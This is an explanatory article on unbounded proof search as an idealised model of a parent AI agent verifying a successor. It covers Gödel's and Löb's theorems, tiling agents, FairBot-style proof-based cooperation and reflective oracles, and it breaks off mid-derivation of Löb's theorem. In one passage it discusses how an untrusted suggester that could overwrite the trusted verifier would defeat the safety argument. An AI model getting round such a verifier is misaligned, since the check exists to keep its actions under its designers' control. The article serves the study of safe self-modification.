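# Unbounded proof search as an ideal model of how a self-modifying agent reasons about its successor

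## The parent agent, its successor and formal proof

Unbounded proof search is an idealised account of how an agent could come to trust an agent it is about to create. The creating agent (the parent) has unlimited time and memory. It searches every possible proof in a fixed system of axioms, and it believes about the agent it creates (the successor) only what it has proved. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, worked on this account in the early 2010s while studying AI systems that might improve themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out its central difficulty in 2013. The account uses older tools from mathematical logic, chiefly from Kurt Gödel's work of 1931.

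The parent agent has a goal and a complete design for a successor, and it must decide whether to switch the successor on. Leaving it off is harmless but achieves nothing. Once on, the successor acts by itself, perhaps for a long time and in situations the parent never examined, and the parent's goal then depends on what the successor does. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain why the parent's grounds for confidence matter so much. People may never design a very capable system directly; they may build a more modest one that later creates it or becomes it. The effects of the final system would then depend entirely on whether the modest one reasoned correctly about its own modifications.

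Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs a whole war. Existing methods of program verification could establish that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying the general's behaviour is a different problem, because it has far more room for clever and unexpected strategies. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, uses chess as a precedent for trusting a machine without knowing what it will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched the tree of possible games. From this they reached a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win. The parent agent seeks the same kind of belief about its successor, but based on a proof rather than informal understanding.

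### Rewriting oneself as building another agent

When an agent reasons about its successor, it hardly matters whether it is editing its own code or building a second machine. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) presents a model in which a single action fixes both what the agent does outside itself, such as moving a robot's arm, and the agent's next internal state. Overwriting its planning routine and building a separate machine are then both actions that result in a machine running certain code, and in either case the parent has to ask what that code will do. Leaving its code unchanged is also a choice of successor, namely an identical one.

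Older formal models assume that an agent's future versions will behave well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, assumes that they will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares instead follow Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treat the agent as a part of its environment. Its future versions are also parts of the environment, so it has to convince itself that they will behave well. This approach is more general. An agent could consider spreading itself over many computers, so that no single machine is "the agent" any more, and judge that plan with the same tools as a plan to change nothing.

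Most work in the field is written with self-modification in mind. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a research project on the problem, notes that theorists usually imagine the two agents as one agent at different times. Yudkowsky extends the idea to a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player is also relying on a later reasoner, since the extra minute is worthwhile only if the player will use it to think about how to win.

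A drawback of treating all these cases alike is that the parent cannot trust its later self simply because it is the same agent. It must derive that trust from its axioms, as it would for a stranger's design.

### Theories, proofs and truth

A theory, written T, is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. A very small one has two axioms about addition, in which S(y) stands for the number after y:

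- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

In this notation 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an instance of an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), from the axiom x + S(y) = S(x + y), with S(0) for x and 0 for y.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), from the axiom x + 0 = x, with S(0) for x.
3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), putting line 2 into line 1.

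A sentence φ is provable in T if some such list ends with φ, and logicians then say that T proves φ. So 1 + 1 = 2 is provable in the small theory. The agents in this literature use much stronger theories. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

A theory strong enough for arithmetic can also express facts about its own proofs. If we give every string of symbols a code number, "this list is a proof of that sentence" becomes a statement about numbers. The sentence □φ, read "box φ", expresses in T that there is a proof of φ in T. For instance, □(1 + 1 = 2) is a true sentence of arithmetic because some number codes a proof like the one above.

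A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Suppose T has the axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number, and we add the axiom S(0) = 0, which makes 0 its own successor. These axioms contradict each other, so by the ordinary rules of logic every sentence now has a proof, including 1 + 1 = 3. An agent reasoning in such a theory could prove that any plan is excellent.

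Soundness is a stronger property. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. The small theory does not prove every true sentence. For example, "for every x, 0 + x = x" is true of the ordinary numbers. The two axioms prove each case of it separately (0 + 0 = 0, then 0 + 1 = 1, then 0 + 2 = 2), but the general sentence does not follow from them. Proving it requires a further principle, induction, by which whatever is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, is true of all numbers.

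If we add the opposite, "there is an x for which 0 + x is not x", as a third axiom, the enlarged theory proves a falsehood, since the new axiom is false. Yet the theory is consistent, because a contradiction would mean that the first two axioms prove the general sentence, which they cannot. A reasoner using this theory would hold a false belief and never derive a contradiction that exposed it. Every sound theory is consistent, since two contradictory sentences cannot both be true, but a consistent theory may not be sound.

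### How a proof search runs

Checking a proof takes no insight, because it only requires confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Finding a proof is harder for people, but a machine with unlimited time can search exhaustively. Proofs are strings over a finite alphabet, so there are only finitely many of each length. The machine writes out all strings of length one, then all of length two, and so on, and checks whether each is a proof in T whose last line is φ.

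If φ has a proof, the proof has finite length, so the search reaches it after finitely many steps. With an alphabet of twenty symbols, the search might have to check about 10¹³⁰ other strings before it reaches a proof a hundred symbols long, which is why the idealisation puts no limit on time.

If φ has no proof, the search never stops. Even after a billion failures, we can't conclude from the search alone that no proof exists, because the next string might be one. One remedy is to search for a proof of φ and a proof of its negation in parallel. For 1 + 1 = 3 this works in any reasonable theory of arithmetic, because the search for a proof of the negation soon ends. It would work for every sentence if T always proved either the sentence or its negation.

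A hypothetical provability oracle would remove the difficulty by reporting at once whether a proof exists. This is a stronger assumption than unlimited time, since no program can decide provability in a theory like ZFC, however long it runs. The literature uses both assumptions. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on the method, applies the term "unbounded" to any program that would need a computer too large to exist physically, and sometimes also to programs that need an oracle of this kind.

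An agent that waits for its proof search to end before acting might wait forever. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by splitting the agent into two parts. An untrusted suggester returns either an error or an action with a proof that the action is at least as good as some default. A trusted verifier checks the proof. If the check fails or no proof arrives, the agent takes the default action.

### Gödel's two theorems

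Gödel's two incompleteness theorems explain why the side-by-side search cannot always succeed, and they limit what a theory can prove about itself. Both apply to consistent theories that contain a certain amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any such theory has sentences in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove (the first theorem), and it cannot prove its own consistency (the second).

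For an undecided sentence, both searches run forever. Adding the sentence as a new axiom settles that case, but the enlarged theory still leaves other sentences undecided. Unlimited computation therefore lets the agent prove everything that follows from its axioms, but not every true sentence.

The second theorem bears more directly on the parent. In T's own language, "T is consistent" is expressed as "there is no proof in T of 0 = 1". T can prove this sentence only if T is inconsistent, so the lack of a proof is no reason to suspect T. A stronger theory can often prove that T is consistent, as ZFC does for ordinary arithmetic, but the same limit applies to the stronger theory. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a parent relying on formal proof will struggle to verify a successor that reasons in a similar way, because it cannot rule out that the successor's theory is inconsistent. Löb's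 theorem, published in 1955, strengthens this restriction.

### When the parent's belief is justified

*Unbounded analysis* describes a parent that works in an environment with known rules, reasons in formal logic, and searches without limit until it reaches "justified logical beliefs" about its successor's effect on that environment. A belief is justified if the parent has a proof of it and the axioms behind the proof are true of the world.

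Suppose a parent agent in a warehouse is considering a successor that will put a 15-kilogram box and a 20-kilogram box on a shelf. One of the parent's axioms states that the shelf can bear 40 kilograms. Since the boxes weigh 35 kilograms together, the parent can prove that the shelf will hold. If damp has weakened the shelf so that it now bears only 30 kilograms, the proof is still valid, but the boxes will fall. The parent can check the proof line by line, but that can't establish whether the axioms are true, because it provides no new information about the shelf.

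Even the axioms of pure arithmetic are true only under some interpretations of their symbols. If the plus sign is read as "minus", the axiom x + S(y) = S(x + y) becomes false, even though the symbols in every proof stay the same. With x = 3 and y = 1, the left side is 3 − 2, or 1, and the right side is the number after 3 − 1, or 3. The discussion of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on this problem, makes the general point that a logic does not contain its own semantics, so its soundness depends on an interpretation from outside it.

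Fallenstein and Soares argue that their agent does at least as well as its default action, as long as one believes that the theorems of T are true. They also accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, where an axiom about a shelf is at best a good approximation. Formal logic suits a successor's source code much better, since an agent can write down exactly what a program's instructions are.

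To rely on a proof it already has, the parent needs only the axioms used in that proof to be true. But it can't inspect in advance every proof its successor may later find, so relying on all of them requires the whole of T to be sound, and the parent needs a reason to believe that it is. Disputes about how a parent can trust reasoning as strong as its own are mostly about where that reason could come from.

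### Why theorists grant unlimited computation

No real machine could carry out the search, as the theorists who use the model know. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a longer paper by Fallenstein and Soares, says real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proof search as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. Theorists remove every time limit to distinguish problems that are hard in principle from those that only take a long time to solve.

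Chess is the standard illustration. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must have a person hidden inside it. He was right about that, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the previous one, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal games. The tree is finite, since the rules end a game in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too large to search. *Unbounded analysis* notes that Deep Blue's victory took another 47 years and several new ideas. Shannon's program was useless for playing, but it corrected Poe's mistake about the kind of work a chess player does.

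*MIRI's Approach* uses the same history to divide open problems in AI into those people could solve by brute force, given a computer the size of Jupiter, and those they could not solve even then. Faster hardware and better shortcuts help with the first kind, but the second requires an idea that researchers don't yet have.

The same test applies to the parent's problem. If a parent on an ordinary computer fails to prove that its successor is safe, the proof may be too long to find. If an unlimited search through T never finds one, T contains no such proof, and the only remedies are to change the axioms or to require something other than that proof.

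## Deriving exactly what the successor will do

The simplest way for the parent to trust its successor is to work out beforehand exactly what the successor will do. The successor is a program whose instructions determine every step it takes, so a parent with unlimited time can follow them from first to last and see the result. Deep Blue's programmers could not do this for its moves.

This kind of prediction requires little else of the parent. The parent does not have to understand the successor's design, so tangled code is no harder to predict than clear code, and it does not have to trust the successor's reasoning. A successor might use a faulty theory and still do the right thing in the situation at hand, and the parent would be able to derive that it does.

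### A run that becomes a proof

Suppose the environment consists of two registers, memory cells that each hold a whole number and start at 0. The goal is for them to hold two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Success pays $20. Leaving both registers at 0 pays $0. This is the null outcome, written ∅, the harmless default if the successor never acts. Any other pair costs $1,000.

With these payoffs, a high probability of success is not enough to justify switching the successor on. If the parent saw a 98 per cent chance of success and a 2 per cent chance of a wrong pair, its expected gain would be $19.60 and its expected loss $20, which is 40 cents worse than doing nothing. So the parent adopts a strict criterion of action (the condition it must meet before it acts) and switches the successor on only if it has proved that doing so leads to the goal.

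The successor tries pairs in order: (0, 0), (0, 1) and so on to (0, 12), then (1, 0), and eventually (12, 12). It can stop at 12 because no larger whole number divides 12. For each pair it works out the sum in its own memory and, if the sum is 8, the product as well. When both are right, it writes the pair into the registers and halts. The list has 169 pairs, and the successor halts at the 33rd. Only three of the pairs it tries get past the test of the sum:

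| Position in the list | Pair | Sum | Product | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, 8) | 8 | 0 | goes on |
| 21 | (1, 7) | 8 | 7 | goes on |
| 33 | (2, 6) | 8 | 12 | writes the pair and halts |

The parent can produce this record before it switches the successor on, by following the program's instructions itself. To turn the record into a proof, it adds the reason for each line. Thirty lines need a proof that a sum is not 8. The other three each need a proof that the sum is 8 and a proof about the product, which is not 12 in the first two and is 12 in the third. T proves these 36 facts in the same way as 1 + 1 = 2, with two more axioms for multiplication: x × 0 = 0 and x × S(y) = (x × y) + x. A few axioms about the environment state what a write instruction does and what each result pays. The last line of the proof is that if the parent switches the successor on, the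 registers will hold 2 and 6 and the pay will be $20.

The method works for tasks of any size, as long as the program halts. A program that halts takes finitely many steps, and each step follows from the previous state by a fixed rule, so T can check the whole record line by line. A single checkable example is enough to make the statement "There is a run of this program that ends by writing (2, 6)" true, and the run is that example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even very weak theories can prove every true statement of this kind. Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no principle of induction, is strong enough.

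This still works if the successor itself looks for proofs in T. For example, the successor might search for a proof that some pair meets the goal and write the first pair for which it finds one. The search ends, so the parent can follow it to the end and prove which pair the successor writes. The parent doesn't need to believe that T is sound in general, because it has checked the only result that matters.

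### Harmless behaviour that T cannot prove

A claim that the successor never does harm is harder to establish, because it covers every step of a run that may have no end. If the successor does harm at some step, T can prove this, because only finitely many steps come before it. But no finite part of the run can establish that harm never occurs, so the parent needs a general argument, which T may not contain.

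For example, Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* describes a machine that goes through all possible proofs in T and halts only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. We can make it a successor by adding an instruction to set both registers to 1, at a cost of $1,000, if it finds such a proof. If T is sound, no such proof exists, so the successor searches forever and the registers stay at 0. But T cannot prove that they will, because a proof that the search never succeeds would be a proof that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

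Programs like this can be quite small. Theorists measure their size by writing them as Turing machines and counting the internal states. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following rules for each of a fixed number of states. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first known example for standard set theory in May 2016. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* page, which tracks the records, lists a 215-state machine from October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Set theory does settle which machines with up to five states halt when they start on a blank tape, so the smallest exception has between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson conjectured that the true figure is at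 most 20.

### What unlimited computation could mean

Whether the parent can ever believe that such a successor is harmless depends on what "unlimited" means. On the weakest reading, the search has no deadline, and the parent believes whatever it eventually proves. It learns the exact action of any successor that halts, and it learns that a successor never halts if T proves this. For the successor that looks for a proof of 0 = 1, the parent keeps searching without ever getting an answer.

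More time alone would not help this parent, but knowing the Busy Beaver number for 215 states would. Tibor Radó defined these numbers in 1962. The Busy Beaver number for a given size is the most steps that any machine of that size takes before halting, counting only machines that eventually halt. With unlimited time and the number for 215 states, the parent could run the 215-state machine for that many steps, see that it had not halted and conclude that it never will. But as Aaronson explains, no program can compute these numbers for every size, since such a program could decide whether any given program halts. Standard set theory also cannot prove the value for 215 states.

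With a provability oracle, the parent does not have to wait. It asks whether T proves that the successor will set both registers to 1, and the oracle answers "no". T can prove the outcome of every run that halts, so the parent can conclude that the successor will never take that action. This belief is true, but T cannot prove it. It depends entirely on the oracle, because a "no" doesn't come with anything a verifier can check, whereas after a "yes" the parent could find a checkable proof.

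The oracle can't settle every question about the successor. Suppose the successor receives an endless series of requests. The parent can use the oracle to find out whether the successor will ever answer a particular request, but the claim that it answers every request combines infinitely many such questions. If T proves that claim, the parent can learn this from the oracle. Otherwise, the parent may have to check one request after another forever. A stronger oracle, able to answer questions about machines that use the first one, would settle the matter. Aaronson describes an endless hierarchy of oracles, each able to answer questions about machines that use the one below it.

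On the most generous reading, the parent knows every arithmetical truth. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* treats the set of all true sentences of arithmetic as a theory. This theory is sound by definition, and it is complete because, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation is true. A parent with this knowledge could correctly believe that a successor never does harm, or that it answers every request, even if T cannot prove it. But Gödel's first theorem implies that no set of axioms a machine could recognise will yield all these truths, so this parent is no longer reasoning from proofs.

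Most of the theory is about parents that search for proofs without a deadline, because the aim is to understand how an agent could justify a belief. An oracle's answers may be correct, but the parent has to accept them without justification.

### When the successor searches without limit too

The parent's advantage shrinks further when the successor is its equal. Let the successor also search T without limit, and let it write (5, 5) if it ever finds a proof that this pair meets the goal. The parent can immediately prove that the pair does not meet the goal, since 5 + 5 = 10. One might expect it to prove just as easily that the successor will never write (5, 5). It cannot, for the following reason:

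1. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the false one that (5, 5) meets the goal.
2. So if there is even one sentence that T does not prove, T is consistent.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself. If T proved that the successor will never find its proof, T would also prove that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T can do that only if it is inconsistent.

The argument applies to every sentence. If T is consistent, it cannot prove that an unlimited search for a proof of any given sentence will fail. A successor that ran the side-by-side search would avoid the problem for (5, 5), since it would halt on finding a proof that the pair fails. It would still face the problem for sentences that T leaves undecided.

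*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the same asymmetry in programs that read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One program in the paper, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (Robinson arithmetic with induction added) that its opponent will cooperate. Another, DefectBot, always defects. FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so it defects too. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that FairBot will do this, since the proof would have to show that FairBot's search fails. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove it.

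A third program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and can prove in the stronger theory that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. A version that used Peano arithmetic for both proofs could not cooperate even with a copy of itself, because it could not prove that the copy would defect against DefectBot.

Predicting that an equal will act can be easier. If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, each run contains another run, and neither program ever finishes. Two FairBots look for proofs instead, and Barasz and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that each finds a proof that the other will cooperate. So an agent can sometimes derive exactly what its equal will do. In these examples it needs a stronger theory only to derive what its equal will *not* do, such as make a $1,000 mistake,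 which is the parent's chief worry.

### Oracles for agents that use the same oracle

Giving both agents an oracle does not solve the problem of equals. An ordinary provability oracle covers the behaviour of ordinary programs, but a successor that consults the oracle is no longer an ordinary program. No oracle can give a correct yes or no answer about every machine that uses that same oracle. Suppose a successor asks such an oracle whether the successor will write (2, 6). The successor then leaves the registers alone if the answer is yes and writes (2, 6) if the answer is no, so either answer is wrong.

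Nobody would want to build the contrary successor, but ordinary conflicts between agents produce the same contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players have unlimited computing power and each other's source code, and each predicts the other correctly. If the first player chooses heads, the second will foresee this and choose tails. The first will foresee that and choose tails as well, which contradicts the assumption that it chose heads. Assuming that the first player chooses tails leads to a contradiction in the same way.

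Their way out is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1 and may itself use the oracle, and a probability p. The oracle answers according to three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, at random.

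The contrary successor now causes no contradiction. If writing (2, 6) counts as returning 1, the successor can ask the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability above one half. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Since the successor does the opposite of the answer, it writes the pair with probability 1 − q. If q were above one half, the successor would write the pair less than half the time, so the rules would require the answer 0 every time, making q zero. If q were below one half, they would similarly make q one. Only q = ½ is consistent, so the successor writes (2, 6) half the time and does nothing the other half. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle obeys the rules for all such questions at once, so its answers are consistent with the behaviour of every program that depends on them.

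A parent can use such an oracle to decide whether to switch the contrary successor on. Doing so pays $20 half the time and $0 otherwise, an average of $10. First the parent puts the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, where losing $1,000 counts as 0 and gaining $20 counts as 1. On this scale the null outcome is worth about 0.980, and switching the successor on is worth about 0.990 on average. The parent then writes a small program that returns 1 with probability

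(value of switching on − value of leaving off + 1) / 2

Here the result is about 0.505. The result is above one half exactly when switching the successor on is better on average. The parent asks the oracle whether this program returns 1 with probability above one half, receives the answer 1 and switches the successor on. The parent never runs the program, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop, even if the environment contains other agents that predict the parent in the same way.

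Fallenstein and colleagues show that when several agents of this kind interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own. In Matching Pennies, for example, each plays heads half the time. Equally powerful agents can therefore predict one another if the predictions are allowed to be probabilities. When a game has several equilibria, different reflective oracles lead to different ones, so what the agents do depends on the oracle they share as well as on their designs.

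Reflective oracles are also least informative about the endless searches that caused trouble earlier. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the rules to programs that may never halt. The oracle must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. If M is certain to run forever, it returns neither, so neither rule applies and any answer is acceptable. A provability oracle would let the parent conclude that the search for a proof of 0 = 1 never ends, whereas a reflective oracle might give any answer about that search.

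No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle for all these questions, but programs can approach the behaviour of agents that use one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable strategies. A program can compute such a strategy through a series of estimates that approach the right answer, but it can never confirm that an estimate is close enough. Some of these strategies come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know the rules of the game in advance. A parent that had to make one irreversible decision would have to act without knowing whether the estimates had settled.

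### Why the parent would have to be the stronger agent

The main objection to predicting every move is that the parent must be stronger than the successor it creates. To prove that a successor searching for proofs in T finds nothing, the parent needs a theory stronger than T. To settle every question about machines with an ordinary oracle, it needs a higher oracle. Reflective oracles avoid the need for a stronger parent only by giving up definite predictions. Researchers originally studied the problem because a modest system might one day create a more capable one, which a parent that can approve only weaker successors could not do.

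The register example has a related weakness. By the 33rd pair, the parent has found the solution itself, so it could write (2, 6) into the registers instead of building a successor. In general, a parent that can derive everything its successor will do already has whatever the successor would have worked out.

Even if an unlimited parent has no need of a cleverer successor, as defenders of exact prediction could argue, it might still want one that can go where the parent cannot and act on what it finds there. The parent does not know in advance what such a successor will observe, so it has to derive a separate action for every possibility. Twenty on/off sensors give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. One such sensor read twenty times gives just as many. Each further reading doubles the number, so thirty readings give more than a billion.

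An unlimited parent could still work through any fixed number of cases, although a parent with a deadline would soon run out of time as the number grew. If the successor keeps taking readings indefinitely, even the unlimited parent never finishes. To approve such a successor, it needs a single proof that covers all the successor's possible actions without deriving any of them individually.

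## Proving that whatever the successor does will be safe

The parent can cover all the successor's actions with one proof if the proof is about how the successor chooses them. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), and Fallenstein and Soares developed it over the next two years. In their view, the parent is justified in trusting a successor if the parent can prove a general statement about the successor's design, such as "whatever this successor does will lead to the goal", even without knowing which actions the successor will take.

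### Knowing the aim without knowing the moves

Deep Blue's programmers had a general belief of this kind. Suppose one of them rereads the code that picks a move. The code looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leaves Deep Blue best off against the opponent's strongest replies. The programmer can conclude, without working out a single move, that in any position, including those that have never occurred in a game, Deep Blue will play the move its search rates highest.

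Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this into the Vingean principle, which requires that a parent be able to trust its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. They named it after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who stressed how hard it is for people to predict an intelligence greater than their own. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts this principle with backward induction, the usual way to analyse a game, in which a player works out what the other player would do at each later point and plans accordingly. Backward induction would require the parent to predict its successor's actions exactly, which it can't do if the successor is smarter.

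In the formal theory, the principle limits what the parent's proofs may contain. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every action" or "there is an observation". The parent may prove that every pair of numbers the successor writes will be correct, but it may not base its approval on a prediction that the successor will write (2, 6).

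A reader of the Arbital page objects that someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all its computations on paper. That is true, and a parent with unlimited time could do the same for any successor that halts. Theorists therefore impose the principle to make the model informative about parents that are weaker than their successors, not because it limits what an unlimited parent can find out. A general proof about the successor's design stays the same length however many actions the successor takes, whereas a record of everything it does grows with every step.

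MIRI's summary of Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report notes that the standard theory of rational choice does not reflect the Vingean principle. In that theory, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The research agenda helps explain the mismatch: standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses. If the parent knows the successor's code, those consequences include everything the code will do in each situation.

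### The trust derivation

Suppose the successor with two registers now receives an endless series of requests, with the registers reset to 0 before each one. Each request gives a sum and a product, and the goal, G, is for the registers to hold two whole numbers with that sum and product. If the sum is 25 and the product is 144, the successor should write 9 and 16. If they are 8 and 13, no such pair exists, and the successor should leave the registers unchanged. The payoffs are as before, and ∅ is again the null outcome.

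The successor's criterion of action is a proof. It writes a pair only after finding a proof in T that writing this pair leads to G for the current request. The parent can then reason as follows, where b stands for any action the successor might take:

1. For every b, if the successor takes b, then □(b leads to G).
2. For every b, if □(b leads to G), then b leads to G.
3. So for every b, if the successor takes b, then b leads to G.
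4. If the successor takes no action, the result is ∅.
5. The successor either acts or does not, so the result is G or ∅.

The parent proves line 1 by reading the successor's code, where the instruction that writes to the registers runs only if a valid proof has passed a test. Line 4 follows from the axioms about the environment, under which the registers stay at 0 if nothing writes to them.

Line 2 applies the soundness schema, the axioms "if φ is provable, then φ". The parent needs these axioms to conclude that the registers will hold the right numbers whenever the successor acts, because otherwise it knows only that a proof of this exists. The conclusion covers every request the successor will ever receive. Since neither G nor ∅ is worse than leaving the successor off, the parent can switch it on.

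This successor could do without proofs. It could add and multiply the two numbers itself before writing them, and the parent could prove that the routines for adding and multiplying are correct. The parent would then not need line 2. But most goals have no calculation that determines in advance whether an action will achieve them. To decide whether a new machine will behave well for as long as it runs, the successor needs a general argument, and in this model every such argument is a proof in T.

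The derivation also has a gap. The parent has proved only "G or ∅", so it cannot switch the successor on if it must prove that an action leads to G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff close the gap by having every agent act on a proof that the action leads to G *or* ∅. Line 3 then becomes the claim that each of the successor's actions leads to G or ∅, and line 5 still follows. The parent has now met its own criterion, and the successor could use the same argument to build a further agent.

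### Why the parent need not examine the search

Line 1 depends only on the test in front of the write instruction, not on how the successor found the pair or the proof. This is why Fallenstein and Soares need not trust their agent's suggester, which proposes actions with proofs. The suggester could search through all proofs in order of length, guess, or follow methods that nobody understands. The parent only has to prove that the verifier, a fairly simple program, checks those proofs correctly.

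Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, described the aim of AI safety as a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". Fallenstein and Soares assign these two goals to different parts of their agent. The verifier is meant to prevent destruction. Any benefit has to come from the suggester, so if the suggester never finds a valid proof, the agent is safe but useless.

The argument assumes that the suggester can affect the world only through the verifier. If the suggester could overwrite the verifier's memory, or if a power surge could trigger the write instruction, line 1 would be false. Fallenstein and Soares model this possibility by assigning a separate probability to a breakdown of the boundary between the agent and its environment, after which the agent's program no longer determines what happens.

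*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a recent version of the same division that does not use unlimited search. Programs can modify themselves only through a small trusted "gate". A proposer, which may be a language model, submits a change with evidence that it is acceptable, and the gate checks the evidence. In one of Amin's systems, a program can change the rules of the programming language it runs in if it supplies a proof that everything that worked before will still give the same result. The gate admitted a rule that treats a number as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refused a rule that would have doubled every numerical result, because no such proof exists for that rule.

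Amin's gates can also be modified, but only through another gate one level up. The parent's problem arises in a similar way when a new verifier needs approval, because the parent then needs to know that whatever the new verifier accepts will be true.

### Doing at least as well as a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares replace the goal G with expected utility, measured from 0 to 1. A fallback policy specifies a default action for each observation, and the agent can take a different action only if it proves that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent has a mathematical definition of expected utility but never has to calculate its value for any action, so using expected utility doesn't break the Vingean principle.

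For an action that creates a successor of the same design, the proof has three parts. First, the value of creating the successor is the average value of what it will do, weighted by the probability of each observation it might make. Second, the successor's fallback policy must be at least as good, on average, as the parent's fallback action. Third, whatever the successor observes, its action must be at least as good as its own fallback.

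Suppose the parent's fallback is to leave some boxes where they are, which is worth 0.45. A successor would inspect a shelf and find it dry with probability 0.79 or damp with probability 0.20. With the remaining probability of 0.01, the boundary breaks down and the result is worth 0. The successor's fallback is to stack the boxes on the floor, which is worth 0.5 if the shelf is dry and 0.4 if it is damp. On average this gives

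0.79 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.475

If the successor never does worse than its fallback, creating it is worth at least 0.475, and the parent can approve it without knowing what it will do with the boxes. But the parent knows only that the successor will have a *proof* that its action is at least as good as the fallback. The parent again needs the soundness schema to conclude that the action really is at least as good.

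### Löb's theorem

If the successor reasons in the same theory as the parent, the box in line 2 refers to the parent's own theory. The parent must then prove, in T, that T's proofs about actions lead to true conclusions. This looks like a modest thing to ask, since "if φ is provable, then φ" does not assert φ or say that φ has a proof. Martin Löb showed that it is not modest at all:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

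Here the arrow means "if … then". Unless T can already prove φ, it cannot prove that a proof of φ would be correct.

Löb's proof relies on three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- **Necessitation.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ, because T can check the proof.
- **Axiom K.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ, we can join them and add ψ as a last line.
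- **Axiom 4.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation again, but now as a statement that T itself proves.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, we can use Gödel's code numbers to construct a sentence L such that T proves L is equivalent to □L → φ. L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Each line below is then provable in T:

1. L → (□L → φ), from the construction of L.
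2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation from line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by axiom K from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by axiom K again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □L → □□L, by axiom 4.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is equivalent to L.
10. □L, by necessitation from line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

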